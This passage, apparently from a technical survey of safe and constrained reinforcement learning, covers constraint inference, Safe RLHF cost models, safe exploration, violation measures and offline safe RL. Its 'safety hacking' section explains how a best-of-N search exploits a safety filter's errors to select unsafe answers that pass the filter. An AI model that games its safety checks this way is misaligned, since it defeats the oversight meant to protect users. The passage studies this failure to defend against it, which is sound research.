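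Experts often follow rules that they have never written down. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such rules from recordings of their behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common procedure, which assumes that the reward is known:

1. Train a policy to maximize the reward under the constraints found so far.
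2. Compare its behaviour with that of the experts.
3. Add a constraint against something the policy does and the experts avoid.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the experts.

Suppose a human courier always takes the detour, giving up 4 points per delivery. The procedure first trains a robot that takes the corridor, then forbids the corridor because the courier never goes there. The next robot takes the detour, and the procedure stops.

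Now suppose the courier stays within the budget of 0.1 bumps by using the corridor on half of all trips. A method that searches only for absolute bans finds none, because the courier uses both routes. The robot then takes the corridor every time and causes 0.2 bumps per delivery, twice the budget. To avoid this, a method has to search for soft constraints, which limit an average and so allow some trips with bumps.

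Many constraints can explain the same recordings. The simplest forbids everything the experts didn't do, but it would prevent the robot from doing anything new. Researchers therefore often look for the smallest set of bans that explains why the experts passed up reward. This set can leave out a serious hazard. If the basement contains exposed wiring but no parcels, the courier gives up no reward by staying away. The method therefore infers no ban, and the robot may enter the basement as soon as someone there orders a parcel.

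A learned ban may carry over to new conditions better than a learned penalty. A penalty of 5 points for using the corridor would also explain the courier's detours, since it lowers the corridor's value from 10 to 5. But if building work cuts the value of the detour to 4, the robot with the penalty returns to the corridor, while the robot with the ban stays out. Liu and colleagues use a similar example. But whether the ban is better depends on why the courier avoided the corridor. If the only reason was that someone was repainting it that week, the robot with the ban will keep avoiding it needlessly after the work is finished.

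Recordings of bad behaviour can help distinguish such cases. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) call it unrealistic to assume designers know all the constraints in advance. They propose learning constraints from good and bad examples, though someone still has to provide an example of each danger. They report fewer violations in a small text-based navigation task after its danger zones changed.

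People can also compare pairs of runs for safety, but a constraint inferred from their comparisons can be too loose or too strict. In tests with a budget of 20, the method proposed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* kept the cost between 17.8 and 20.7. One rival method went over budget on all six tasks. Another stayed well within budget on a navigation task, but its return was only 5.8, compared with 23.5 for the method given the true cost.

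### Separate models for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains one model to predict how helpful people find a language model's answers and another to predict how harmful they find them. A single ranking would force annotators to weigh the two against each other. For example, a detailed answer to a question about how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

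Annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and it counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model $C(x, y)$ learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, which fix zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. Its estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe is

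$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-C(x,y)}}$$

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

Here $d$ is a safety margin, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit during training. After three rounds of this training, human evaluators judged the answers of Alpaca-7B, a small language model, both more helpful and less harmful.

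This average is harder to interpret than a count of bumps. Suppose half of a model's answers have a cost of −2 (a 12% chance of being unsafe) and half have a cost of 2 (an 88% chance). The average cost is zero, so the model just meets the limit, yet about half of its answers are unsafe. A positive $d$ makes the limit stricter but doesn't cap the share of unsafe answers.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors to Safe RLHF, including one that replaces its constraint on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee. The stronger guarantee still applies to a learned cost, so it protects against real harm only to the extent that the cost measures it.

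### How a search finds a filter's mistakes

A developer can use a learned safety model as a filter instead of limiting an average. The system samples many answers, discards those the filter judges unsafe and returns the one with the highest reward among the rest. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show that this system can return many unsafe answers even when the filter makes few mistakes. They call it safety hacking when the system selects an answer that passes the filter but violates the true safety criterion.

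Let $p$ be the probability that a sampled answer is unsafe, passes the filter and has a higher reward score than any safe answer that could pass. If even one of the $N$ samples is of this kind, the system returns an unsafe answer. All $N$ samples avoid it with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$P(\text{safety hacking}) \ge 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With $p = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.63 for 100 samples and 0.99 for 500. Drawing many samples to improve the answer therefore makes an unsafe answer almost certain.

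Unsafe answers need not always outscore safe ones for this to happen. For any score $t$, let $a$ be the probability that a sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and let $b$ be the same probability for an unsafe sample. The system returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one unsafe answer passes with a score above $t$ and no safe one does. The probability of this is

$$(1 - a)^N - (1 - a - b)^N$$

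If $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0.01$, this gives 57% for 100 samples. As $N$ grows, the result depends increasingly on whether safe or unsafe answers have more extreme scores. This resembles over-optimization of a reward model, except that the filter's errors determine which unsafe answers can be selected.

A filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the risk. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which the average errors of both the filter and the reward model become arbitrarily small, but a large enough search still finds an unsafe answer. If that answer comes up once in 10,000 samples, 30,000 samples are enough to select it with 95% probability.

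The effect was much milder in real language models. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard, a widely used safety model, and ranked them with Beaver, a helpfulness reward model from the Safe RLHF project. They then used a separate classifier to check whether the selected answers were really unsafe.

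| Ranking model | Samples | Safety hacking | No safe answer passed the filter | An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

With more samples, the system nearly always had a safe answer to choose from, but Beaver more often scored an unsafe one higher. Replacing Beaver with Skywork, another reward model, reversed the trend even though the answers and the filter stayed the same. Beaver's training may explain part of the difference, because its annotators ranked answers by helpfulness without regard to harm. These rates apply to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and they depend on a classifier that also makes mistakes.

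As a remedy, Wachi and colleagues penalize the system for departing too far from a random choice among the answers that pass the filter. They measure the departure with the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$. If a share $\kappa$ of the passing answers is unsafe, then

$$P(\text{safety hacking}) \le \kappa + \sqrt{\chi^2\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

With $\kappa = 0.025$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the probability is at most 18%, however many answers the system samples. But the remedy does not distinguish safe from unsafe answers among those that pass, so it can still favour unsafe ones. Even a random choice among the passing answers would be unsafe 2.5% of the time. The remedy can also do worse than an ordinary search when the reward model ranks safe answers highly. With Skywork and 256 samples, it selected unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the ordinary search.

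The theory assumes that the system draws samples independently and filters them once, so it does not cover agents that use the result of one attempt to plan the next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such agents could exploit a filter's errors more strongly, but have not tested this.

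## Staying safe while still learning

Suppose the building manager has chosen the right rewards, an accurate bump sensor and the right budget of 0.1. A robot that learns by trial and error still doesn't know at first that the corridor's bump rate is 0.2, and the cost function counts each bump correctly but only after the robot has hit someone.

Most constrained learning methods, including the Lagrangian method, aim for a final policy that keeps within its budget. Safe exploration is stricter. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the requirement as

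$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every } n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

where $\pi_n$ is the policy that the agent uses in episode $n$. A final policy can be safe even if training caused thousands of bumps. Under the stricter requirement, even the first policy must keep within the budget, and the agent has to choose it before it has any data.

### What a test costs

Suppose the manager wants to be 95% confident that the corridor's bump rate is below 0.1. If the rate were 0.1 or higher, the probability of 29 trips without a bump would be at most $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. So 29 is the smallest number of bump-free trips that is enough.

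But the true rate is 0.2, so 29 trips would cause 5.8 bumps on average. The manager can stop the test at the first bump, because the corridor has then failed, but the robot will still hit someone in 99.8% of such tests. The test also rejects many corridors that are safe enough. A corridor with a true rate of 0.05, half the limit, passes only 23% of the time.

### What the learner has to know beforehand

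Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an agent cannot explore an unknown CMDP without violating constraints unless its designer makes further assumptions, because it cannot know that an action is unsafe before trying it. The actions it can safely take therefore depend on what it knows at the start.

Suppose the robot knows that the detour causes no bumps and that a trip can cause at most one. It can then take the corridor on 10% of deliveries from the first day, because even a corridor where it hit someone every time would cost only 0.1 bumps per delivery. Collecting 29 corridor trips this way takes about 290 deliveries. If six of those trips end in a bump, the robot can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.37, and it can raise its corridor share to 27%. With more data the share approaches 50%. (A robot that recalculates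 after every trip needs wider margins, because each calculation is another chance to be wrong.)

The drawback is a slow start, with the robot earning 6.4 points per delivery instead of 8. It also still bumps into people, because the budget allows some bumps. With a budget of zero, it could never try the corridor.

A recovery policy is another kind of prior knowledge. It takes over when the agent gets close to danger and brings it back to safety, like the backup controller in some shields. Suppose the recovery policy backs the robot out of the corridor when someone steps in front of it, and this prevents nine bumps out of ten. The 29 trips then cause 0.58 bumps on average instead of 5.8. The robot still learns how dangerous the corridor is, because each takeover shows where it would probably have hit someone.

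A recovery policy also needs a rule for when it takes over. Some methods learn this rule from a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of each action. But Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, note that a safety critic needs examples of unsafe events before it can predict them. They instead collect data with a behaviour policy that stays in safe states but is random enough to try different actions there, and they use a KL penalty to keep the learned policy close to it.

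The method mostly did well on CartPole, a simple simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, but performed poorly when it had only an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy. Lim and colleagues assume without proof that the behaviour policy is safe. A delivery robot whose behaviour policy used only the detour would train safely but never learn the value of taking the corridor.

### Growing a safe set

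If safety changes gradually from place to place, an agent can infer that a place is safe before going there. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) built the SafeMDP algorithm on this idea in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. The algorithm assumes the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. A state $s$ is safe if its safety value $g(s)$ is at or above a threshold $h$, and the values of two states differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

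Suppose the delivery robot explores a basement where the floor's grip varies. It slips if the grip is below 0.4, and the grip changes by at most 0.1 per metre. SafeMDP then works as follows:

1. The robot starts in a small set of states that it knows to be safe and can move around in freely.
2. It measures the grip and updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the grip everywhere, with a margin of error that is wider far from any measurement.
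3. It certifies new states using the lower end of that margin. If the grip at the starting point is at least 0.6, every spot within two metres must have a grip of at least 0.4.
4. From the certified states, it adds those that it can reach in one move from its old safe set and from which it can return through certified states.
5. It looks for states in the safe set where a good measurement could certify something new, and picks the one with the widest margin of error.
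6. It drives there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and repeats the process until no such state remains or the margins are small enough.

If the robot finds a grip of at least 0.7 at a point two metres from the start, it can certify another three metres. Suppose those three metres include a step down that is too high for the robot to climb back up. The robot leaves out the floor below the step, even if the grip there is excellent, because it could not return.

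The safety argument takes one line. If $\ell(s')$ is the lower end of the margin at a state $s'$ that is already in the safe set, and $d(s,s')$ is the distance to a new state $s$, then

$$g(s) \;\ge\; g(s') - L\,d(s,s') \;\ge\; \ell(s') - L\,d(s,s') \;\ge\; h$$

The first inequality holds because the grip changes gradually, the second because the margin contains the true value, and the third because it is the rule for certifying a state. The margins are statistical, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It can also fail if $L$ is too low. If the grip can change by 0.3 per metre, a spot one metre from the start could have a grip of only 0.3, and the robot would certify it and slip.

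SafeMDP explores everything it can safely reach, but this may exclude the best part of the building. If a slippery strip crosses the basement, the robot will never certify the dry floor beyond it as safe.

Gaussian processes also become slow, because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace them with a weighted average of nearby measurements, whose update time does not depend on the total number of measurements. They tested this on a map of real Martian terrain, where a simulated rover had to avoid slopes steeper than 29 degrees. Their method explored in 0.8 seconds without entering an unsafe cell, while a Gaussian-process method took 10.7 seconds and entered one.

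Other parts of the result are less convincing. Murali and colleagues report 1,979 certified safe states, but the grid they describe has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe. They also used the same value of $L$ for Mars as for randomly generated grids, although the guarantee requires an $L$ that is valid for the Mars terrain.

### Staying safe in every plausible model

An agent may not know where its actions lead. Vignola and colleagues have it learn a model of their effects from data, then generate many versions of the model that fit that data. Its next policy must stay within a slightly tightened budget in every version.

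Suppose the robot has five models of the corridor, with bump rates of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. If it plans with the average of 0.2, it takes the corridor on half its trips. If it has to stay within the budget in every model, it takes the corridor on a third. If the true rate is 0.25, the first policy would cause 0.125 bumps per delivery and break the budget, while the second would cause 0.083.

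A policy this cautious might never reach situations the agent could learn from. Vignola and colleagues therefore require each run to pass through situations where the models' predictions are sufficiently uncertain. When no safe policy can meet this requirement, the agent stops exploring.

In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the method kept within the cost limit throughout training, but a version that planned with the average model broke the limit in both. Another test used a real remote-controlled racing car that had to drive around a pile of tyres, where the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The car started with a policy trained on recordings of real drives and continued to learn on the track. Over three training runs, it earned more reward than the starting policy and kept within its limit, while the average-model version had higher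 costs.

The safety proof applies to Gaussian-process models, but the car used a set of neural networks. Like the delivery robot's budget, the limit covers only expected cost.

### States with no way back

An agent cannot learn from a mistake that ends its learning. Suppose the corridor has an open stairwell, and the robot falls into it on 1% of its trips there. The robot has a 75% chance of completing 29 trips without a fall, but only a 0.7% chance of completing 500. To show with 95% confidence that the fall rate is below 0.1%, the manager would need 2,995 trips without a fall. At the true rate of 1%, that many trips would destroy about 30 robots.

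Learning algorithms often assume that every episode begins afresh. Resetting a simulator takes no effort, but in a real building someone has to fetch the robot, and a reset can't undo an injury or repair a robot that has fallen down the stairs. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their method in effect needs manual resets, which are difficult to arrange in practice.

SafeMDP avoids such states by requiring that the agent be able to return. An earlier method by Moldovan and Abbeel had a similar rule, but Turchetta and colleagues note that it had to solve a large linear program at every step. SafeMDP's rule can be too strict. It would keep the robot off the floor below the step even if that floor were a safe area where the robot could work indefinitely.

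### Violations that cancel

Researchers often measure learning by its regret, the total reward an agent loses by not using the best feasible policy from the start. Cumulative violation is the corresponding total for cost. With $K$ episodes and a best feasible policy $\pi^*$, the usual definitions are

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k)\big), \qquad \text{violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

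Terms in either sum can be negative, so a very cautious episode can cancel a dangerous one. The strong versions of both measures count only the positive terms. The table compares them for three ways of making 1,000 deliveries, treating each delivery as an episode.

| Behaviour | Regret | Violation | Strong regret | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin each time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
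| Alternate between routes | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Corridor 500 times, then detour 500 times | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |

All three cause 100 bumps on average. If the manager cares only about that total, alternating is as good as tossing a coin, and the strong measure is too strict. But the third robot causes all its bumps in the first half, at twice the permitted rate, and its later caution makes the total look acceptable. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses the strong measure to rule out this kind of cancellation. Cancellation makes even less sense in anaesthesia, where giving a patient too little tomorrow does not undo the harm of an overdose today.

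The Lagrangian method's oscillations produce such cancellations. Over the first ten rounds of the robot's Lagrangian training, the violations sum to 0.05 if negative ones count, but to 0.36 if they do not. Müller and colleagues found the same problem in small, randomly generated CMDPs, where the standard method kept breaking the constraint for as long as it ran. A higher learning rate made the oscillations faster but no smaller.

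They reduced the oscillations by adding two terms to the Lagrangian, one that rewards randomness in the policy and one that discourages large multipliers. They then proved that strong regret and strong violation both grow no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving the bound on it takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes. In their experiments, settings chosen by hand worked better than those from the proof.

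Cancellation in the reward total is less of a problem once the strong violation is small. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) explains that a policy can earn more than the best safe policy only when it exceeds the budget, and then by at most the excess times the best multiplier. With the robot's multiplier of 20, always taking the corridor earns 2 points more than the coin toss, which is exactly this maximum.

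### A guarantee without cancellation

In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) prove a much stronger limit on violations. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, adds a safety margin to the same kind of modified Lagrangian. The agent aims to stay below its budget by this margin, which shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/6}$, where $t$ is the episode number.

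Suppose the robot's margin starts at 0.04. It aims for 0.06 bumps per delivery, which means a corridor share of 30% and a reward of 7.2. It still meets the budget if its real bump rate is up to 0.04 above this target. By episode 64 the margin has shrunk to 0.02 and the reward has risen to 7.6, and by episode 4,096 they are 0.01 and 7.8.

In the proof, the margin eventually covers the agent's remaining errors in every episode, so later episodes add nothing to the total violation. Strong violation therefore grows at most like a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes $T$. Strong regret grows no faster than about $T^{5/6}$, so halving the bound on the average reward loss per episode takes 64 times as many episodes.

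A nearly constant bound on total violation can still be large, because the proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode of an early period. The bound on that period's length grows with at least the ninth power of the number of steps in an episode. The guarantee also assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit, although the agent need not know which policy does.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random CMDPs with 20 states and five actions. It kept violations near zero while two rival methods oscillated, though with a fixed budget it lost slightly more reward than one of them. But they multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ to avoid excessive caution, so the experiments do not test the margin used in the proof.

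*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier algorithm that limits both strong measures to about $\sqrt{K}$. It loses less reward than FlexDOME in the long run, but its bound on violations keeps growing. It also needs much more computation and a strictly safe policy to start from.

### Practising in a simulator

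A designer can avoid dangerous trials by training the agent in a simulator, where neither bumps nor 2,995 trips past a stairwell can hurt anyone. The safety of the final policy then depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulated corridor has a bump rate of 0.15, the robot learns to use it on two thirds of its trips. In the real building, that causes 0.133 bumps per delivery, a third more than the budget allows.

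A margin can cover this gap if the designer knows how large the gap might be. Suppose the simulated rate is at most 0.08 too low. The robot then plans for a rate of 0.23 and takes the corridor on 43% of its trips. It causes 0.087 real bumps per delivery and earns 7.7 points, slightly less than the best possible 8.

Vignola and colleagues use a number $B$ to limit how far the real system can differ from the initial model, whether that model comes from a simulator or from recorded data. Their guarantee requires many more sampled models as $B$ grows. For a system with four state variables, their formula requires at least 9,000 sampled models for 95% confidence if $B$ is 2, and at least 200 million if $B$ is 3. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but their proof does not apply when fewer are used.

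The simulator cannot supply $B$ itself. If its simulated people always step aside for the robot, more simulated trips will not reveal that real people don't always do so. Someone has to compare the simulator with the real corridor, for example by walking beside the robot on its first trips and stopping it by hand.

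## Learning from fixed data

A building that has used delivery robots for years has records of what happens in its corridors. A new robot that learns offline, from these records alone, cannot hurt anyone while it trains, but it also cannot correct its mistakes. If it underestimates how long a route takes, the error remains until the manager puts the robot to work.

### Why unrecorded actions look good

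Many algorithms learn an action value $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. For each recorded step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, they make the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the new estimate builds on another estimate. The reward and the next state come from the records, but the maximum runs over every action in $s'$, including unrecorded actions whose values the network has to extrapolate. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem by its standard name, extrapolation error, which means that value estimates become unreliable when a policy chooses actions outside the data.

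Some guesses are too high and others too low, but a robot that picks the route with the highest guess tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose the records cover the corridor and the detour, worth 10 and 6, and the building has ten other routes, each really worth 5. If the network's guesses for those ten have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4, the highest guess averages 11.2. About two times in three, at least one of the ten looks better than the corridor, and the robot then earns 5 instead of 10. A robot learning online would try that route, lower its estimate and eventually return to the corridor. Bootstrapping increases the error in longer tasks because it passes each overestimate back to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.9, an overestimate of 1 point added at every state can build up to 10 points.

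The usual remedy is pessimism. PEVI, an algorithm for small problems, subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of records $n(s,a)$ grows. In discounted form, its estimate is

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \frac{b}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The average over $s'$ uses transition probabilities estimated from the records, and an action with no records gets the lowest possible value. With $b = 4$, a corridor with 100 recorded trips scores 9.6 and a detour with 400 scores 5.8, so the robot takes the corridor. The drawback is that the robot will never use a lift worth 12, because the lift has only one recorded trip and so scores 8.

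Counting works only if the same states recur. Implicit Q-learning, which Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, use for their reward estimates, avoids asking about unrecorded actions at all. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to the values of recorded actions by minimizing

$$\big|\,\omega - \mathbb{1}(u < 0)\,\big|\, u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad 0.5 < \omega < 1$$

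The loss is larger when a recorded action's value is above $V(s)$ than when it is below by the same amount, which pushes $V(s)$ towards the value of the best recorded action. If the records contain equal numbers of corridor and detour trips, $V(s)$ is 9.6 at $\omega = 0.9$ and approaches 10 as $\omega$ approaches 1. The calculation does not use the ten unrecorded routes.

### Good behaviour from a wrong reward

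Pessimism can also hide a bad reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on standard datasets after replacing the reward with zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, or the negative of the true reward. They compared these agents with others trained on the true reward and with agents that imitated the data. The study covered five algorithms, 15 datasets of simulated walking and running robots, and 15 robot-arm tasks, with about 16,000 agents trained in total.

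In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. On several datasets for this task, agents trained on the wrong rewards did much better than the policy that had collected the data, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the three wrong rewards gave them an incentive to do so.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the data. Recorded runs ended when the robot fell, so the longest runs were usually the best ones. A pessimistic agent avoids situations the data don't cover, and the robot could stay within the data for long only if it kept hopping. Before training on the wrong rewards, the researchers had also removed the final steps of runs that ended early, which left a gap in the data where the robot fell. The range of situations in the data therefore gave the agents information about the task even without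 a useful reward.

Their theorem describes this as a CMDP that the agent solves without being told to. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of a state and action in the data, and $\tilde J$ the expected return under the wrong reward. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi} \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\big(\mu(s_t,a_t) = 0\big)\Big] \le 0$$

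The cost here is leaving the data, and its budget is zero. Apart from technical assumptions, the policy is close to optimal under the true reward if three conditions hold:

- The data include the states and actions that an optimal policy would visit.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
- Every policy that nearly solves the problem above also does well under the true reward. Li and colleagues call such data positively biased.

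The third condition matters most, and it did not hold in several tests. A simulated cheetah's recorded runs all lasted 1,000 steps, however well it ran, so an agent could not learn how to run just by staying within the data. Agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better there than imitation. On one cheetah dataset, with runs that scored anywhere from 0 to nearly 100, performance fell as the reward became more wrong. The true reward mattered more on datasets collected by many different policies, because an agent could stay within the data in many ways. Results also depended on the algorithm. Conservative Q-learning, a popular method, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the two-legged walker datasets.

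A few records can change what the delivery robot learns. In a set of 1,000 recorded deliveries, 500 go through the corridor, 490 take the detour and ten end with the parcel dumped at the nearest door, where the faulty sensor gives 12 points. With the penalty weight $b = 4$, dumping scores 10.7 and the corridor 9.8, so the robot dumps every parcel. If the manager deletes those ten records, the robot has no data on dumping and takes the corridor every time, even though the sensor is still faulty. Without those records, it would deliver every parcel even if the sensor's reward were reversed in sign, though it would take the detour. Varied data, which researchers usually want, also contain more behaviour that a flawed reward could lead an agent to choose.

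Li and colleagues suggest testing every offline algorithm with wrong rewards as well as the true one. If an algorithm scores well either way, its benchmark result depends more on the dataset than on how it uses the reward.

### Over-optimizing a fixed set of comparisons

When developers train a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons, the data provide little evidence about an answer that appears in few of them, just as a few recorded trips provide little evidence about a route.

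If people preferred the corridor to the detour in 98 of 100 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model with $\eta = 1$ puts the corridor 3.9 points above the detour. A third route, across the courtyard, appears in one comparison with the detour and wins it. Its best-fitting score is infinite, because every increase makes that one win more probable. Yet a courtyard route that is really 1 point worse than the detour would win a single comparison 27% of the time. In practice, training keeps the score finite, but it can still be far too high, and a policy trained on it will cross the courtyard.

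A pessimistic learner scores each option by its lowest plausible value. At 95% confidence, the corridor is at least 2.7 points better than the detour, while the courtyard could be as much as 2.9 points worse, so the robot takes the corridor. In 2023 Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the comparisons cover good behaviour well enough.

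Methods that fit the policy directly to comparisons have a related weakness. In the simplest of them, the training loss depends only on how the policy's relative preference between the two compared answers has changed since the start. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for corridor, detour and nearest door, these two policies fit the corridor comparisons equally well:

| Policy | Corridor | Detour | Nearest door |
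|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Second | 4.9% | 0.1% | 95% |

Both policies make the corridor 49 times as likely as the detour. The data contain no comparisons involving the nearest door, so the loss doesn't penalise a policy for choosing it. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) adds a term that rewards the policy for giving answers from a trusted source, such as the preferred answers in the data, and proves that this works as a form of pessimism. If the preferred answer is the corridor, the term favours the first policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty, for much the same reason that Laidlaw and colleagues used one with proxy rewards. It proves that the data then need to cover only a good policy, not every policy. Neither method can correct comparisons in which people preferred the wrong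 answer.

### Low for reward, high for cost

For a constraint, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. If the records contain five corridor trips, the chance that none had a bump is $0.8^5$, or 0.33. A learner that trusts records with no bumps estimates a bump rate of zero and uses the corridor for every delivery, which causes 0.2 bumps per delivery, twice the budget. If the building had 20 such corridors, each with five recorded trips, six or seven would look safe, and a learner seeking reward would choose among those.

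A careful learner would instead plan for the highest plausible bump rate, which after five trips without a bump is 0.45 at 95% confidence. If the robot knows that the detour is safe, it can take the corridor on 22% of its trips, and the actual result is 0.044 bumps per delivery. An online robot could start this way and collect the 29 trips that the earlier test requires, but an offline robot has to stay at 22%.

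Pessimism therefore has to work in opposite directions for reward and cost. Keswani and colleagues train two networks for each and use

$$\hat Q_r = \min(\hat Q_{r,1},\, \hat Q_{r,2}), \qquad \hat Q_h = \max(\hat Q_{h,1},\, \hat Q_{h,2})$$

where $r$ stands for reward and $h$ for hazard, the worst future violation. If two networks put the corridor's bump rate at 0.12 and 0.28, the higher figure allows a corridor share of 36%. A designer who copied the reward rule and took the minimum would allow 83%, which causes 0.167 bumps per delivery. Bootstrapping creates the same danger, because the hazard estimate assumes that the agent will later choose its safest action. If that choice includes unrecorded actions, the estimate can be too low simply because nobody has tried them. Keswani and colleagues avoid this with a mirrored version of implicit Q-learning's loss, which moves the estimate towards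 the safest recorded action.

### Records without accidents

Companies try to prevent accidents, so their records may contain few or none. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that such data can still include states from which an accident is unavoidable. Suppose the robot is driving at 2 metres per second towards a person 1.5 metres away and needs 2 metres to brake. A supervisor grabs it and the recording stops, so the records contain no bump. A learner that treats every recorded state as safe would not learn that this one is dangerous.

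If the data do include violations, a learner can work backwards from them. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with the set of all currently safe states. They then repeatedly remove states from which the recorded behaviour rarely or never leads to a state still in the set. With steps of half a second, the first round keeps the state of the robot in the example, because the robot can travel less than 0.9 metres in the first step if it brakes. The second round removes that state, because the robot reaches the person after one second. Wang and Zhang report that their method met the average cost limit on all 17 benchmark tasks they tried. If the data include no violations, however, the first round removes nothing.

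Xue and colleagues fill this gap with a written description of the danger. Their method, PROCO, works in four steps:

1. A large language model turns the description into a cost function that is deliberately too strict, for instance one that counts coming within half a metre of a person as a violation.
2. The method checks this function against up to 100 recorded violations, if there are any, and against the share of safe records that it flags.
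3. It learns a model of the robot's movements from the data and simulates short runs from recorded states, keeping those that end in a violation.
4. It uses those runs to learn which states the robot can no longer escape from.

The strict cost function shortens the simulation from one second, when the robot reaches the person, to 0.6 seconds, when it comes within half a metre of them. This helps because a learned model makes smaller errors over shorter periods.

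Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks by adding it to three existing methods. They removed the violations from each task's dataset, keeping 100 per task to check the cost function. The rewards below are scaled by the range of rewards in the data, and a cost of 1 or less counts as safe.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Safe tasks out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
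| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |

FISOR aims for zero violations, but when its data contained no violations, it was safe on none of the tasks. PROCO made all three methods much safer but cut their reward by half or more. The test is also more lenient than the goal of zero violations suggests. Xue and colleagues divided costs by 10, so a policy with ten units of cost per episode still counts as safe. When they put all the violations back into the data, PROCO still improved safety but gave up some reward, so choosing it over FISOR became a trade-off between safety and reward.

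### One label for a whole run

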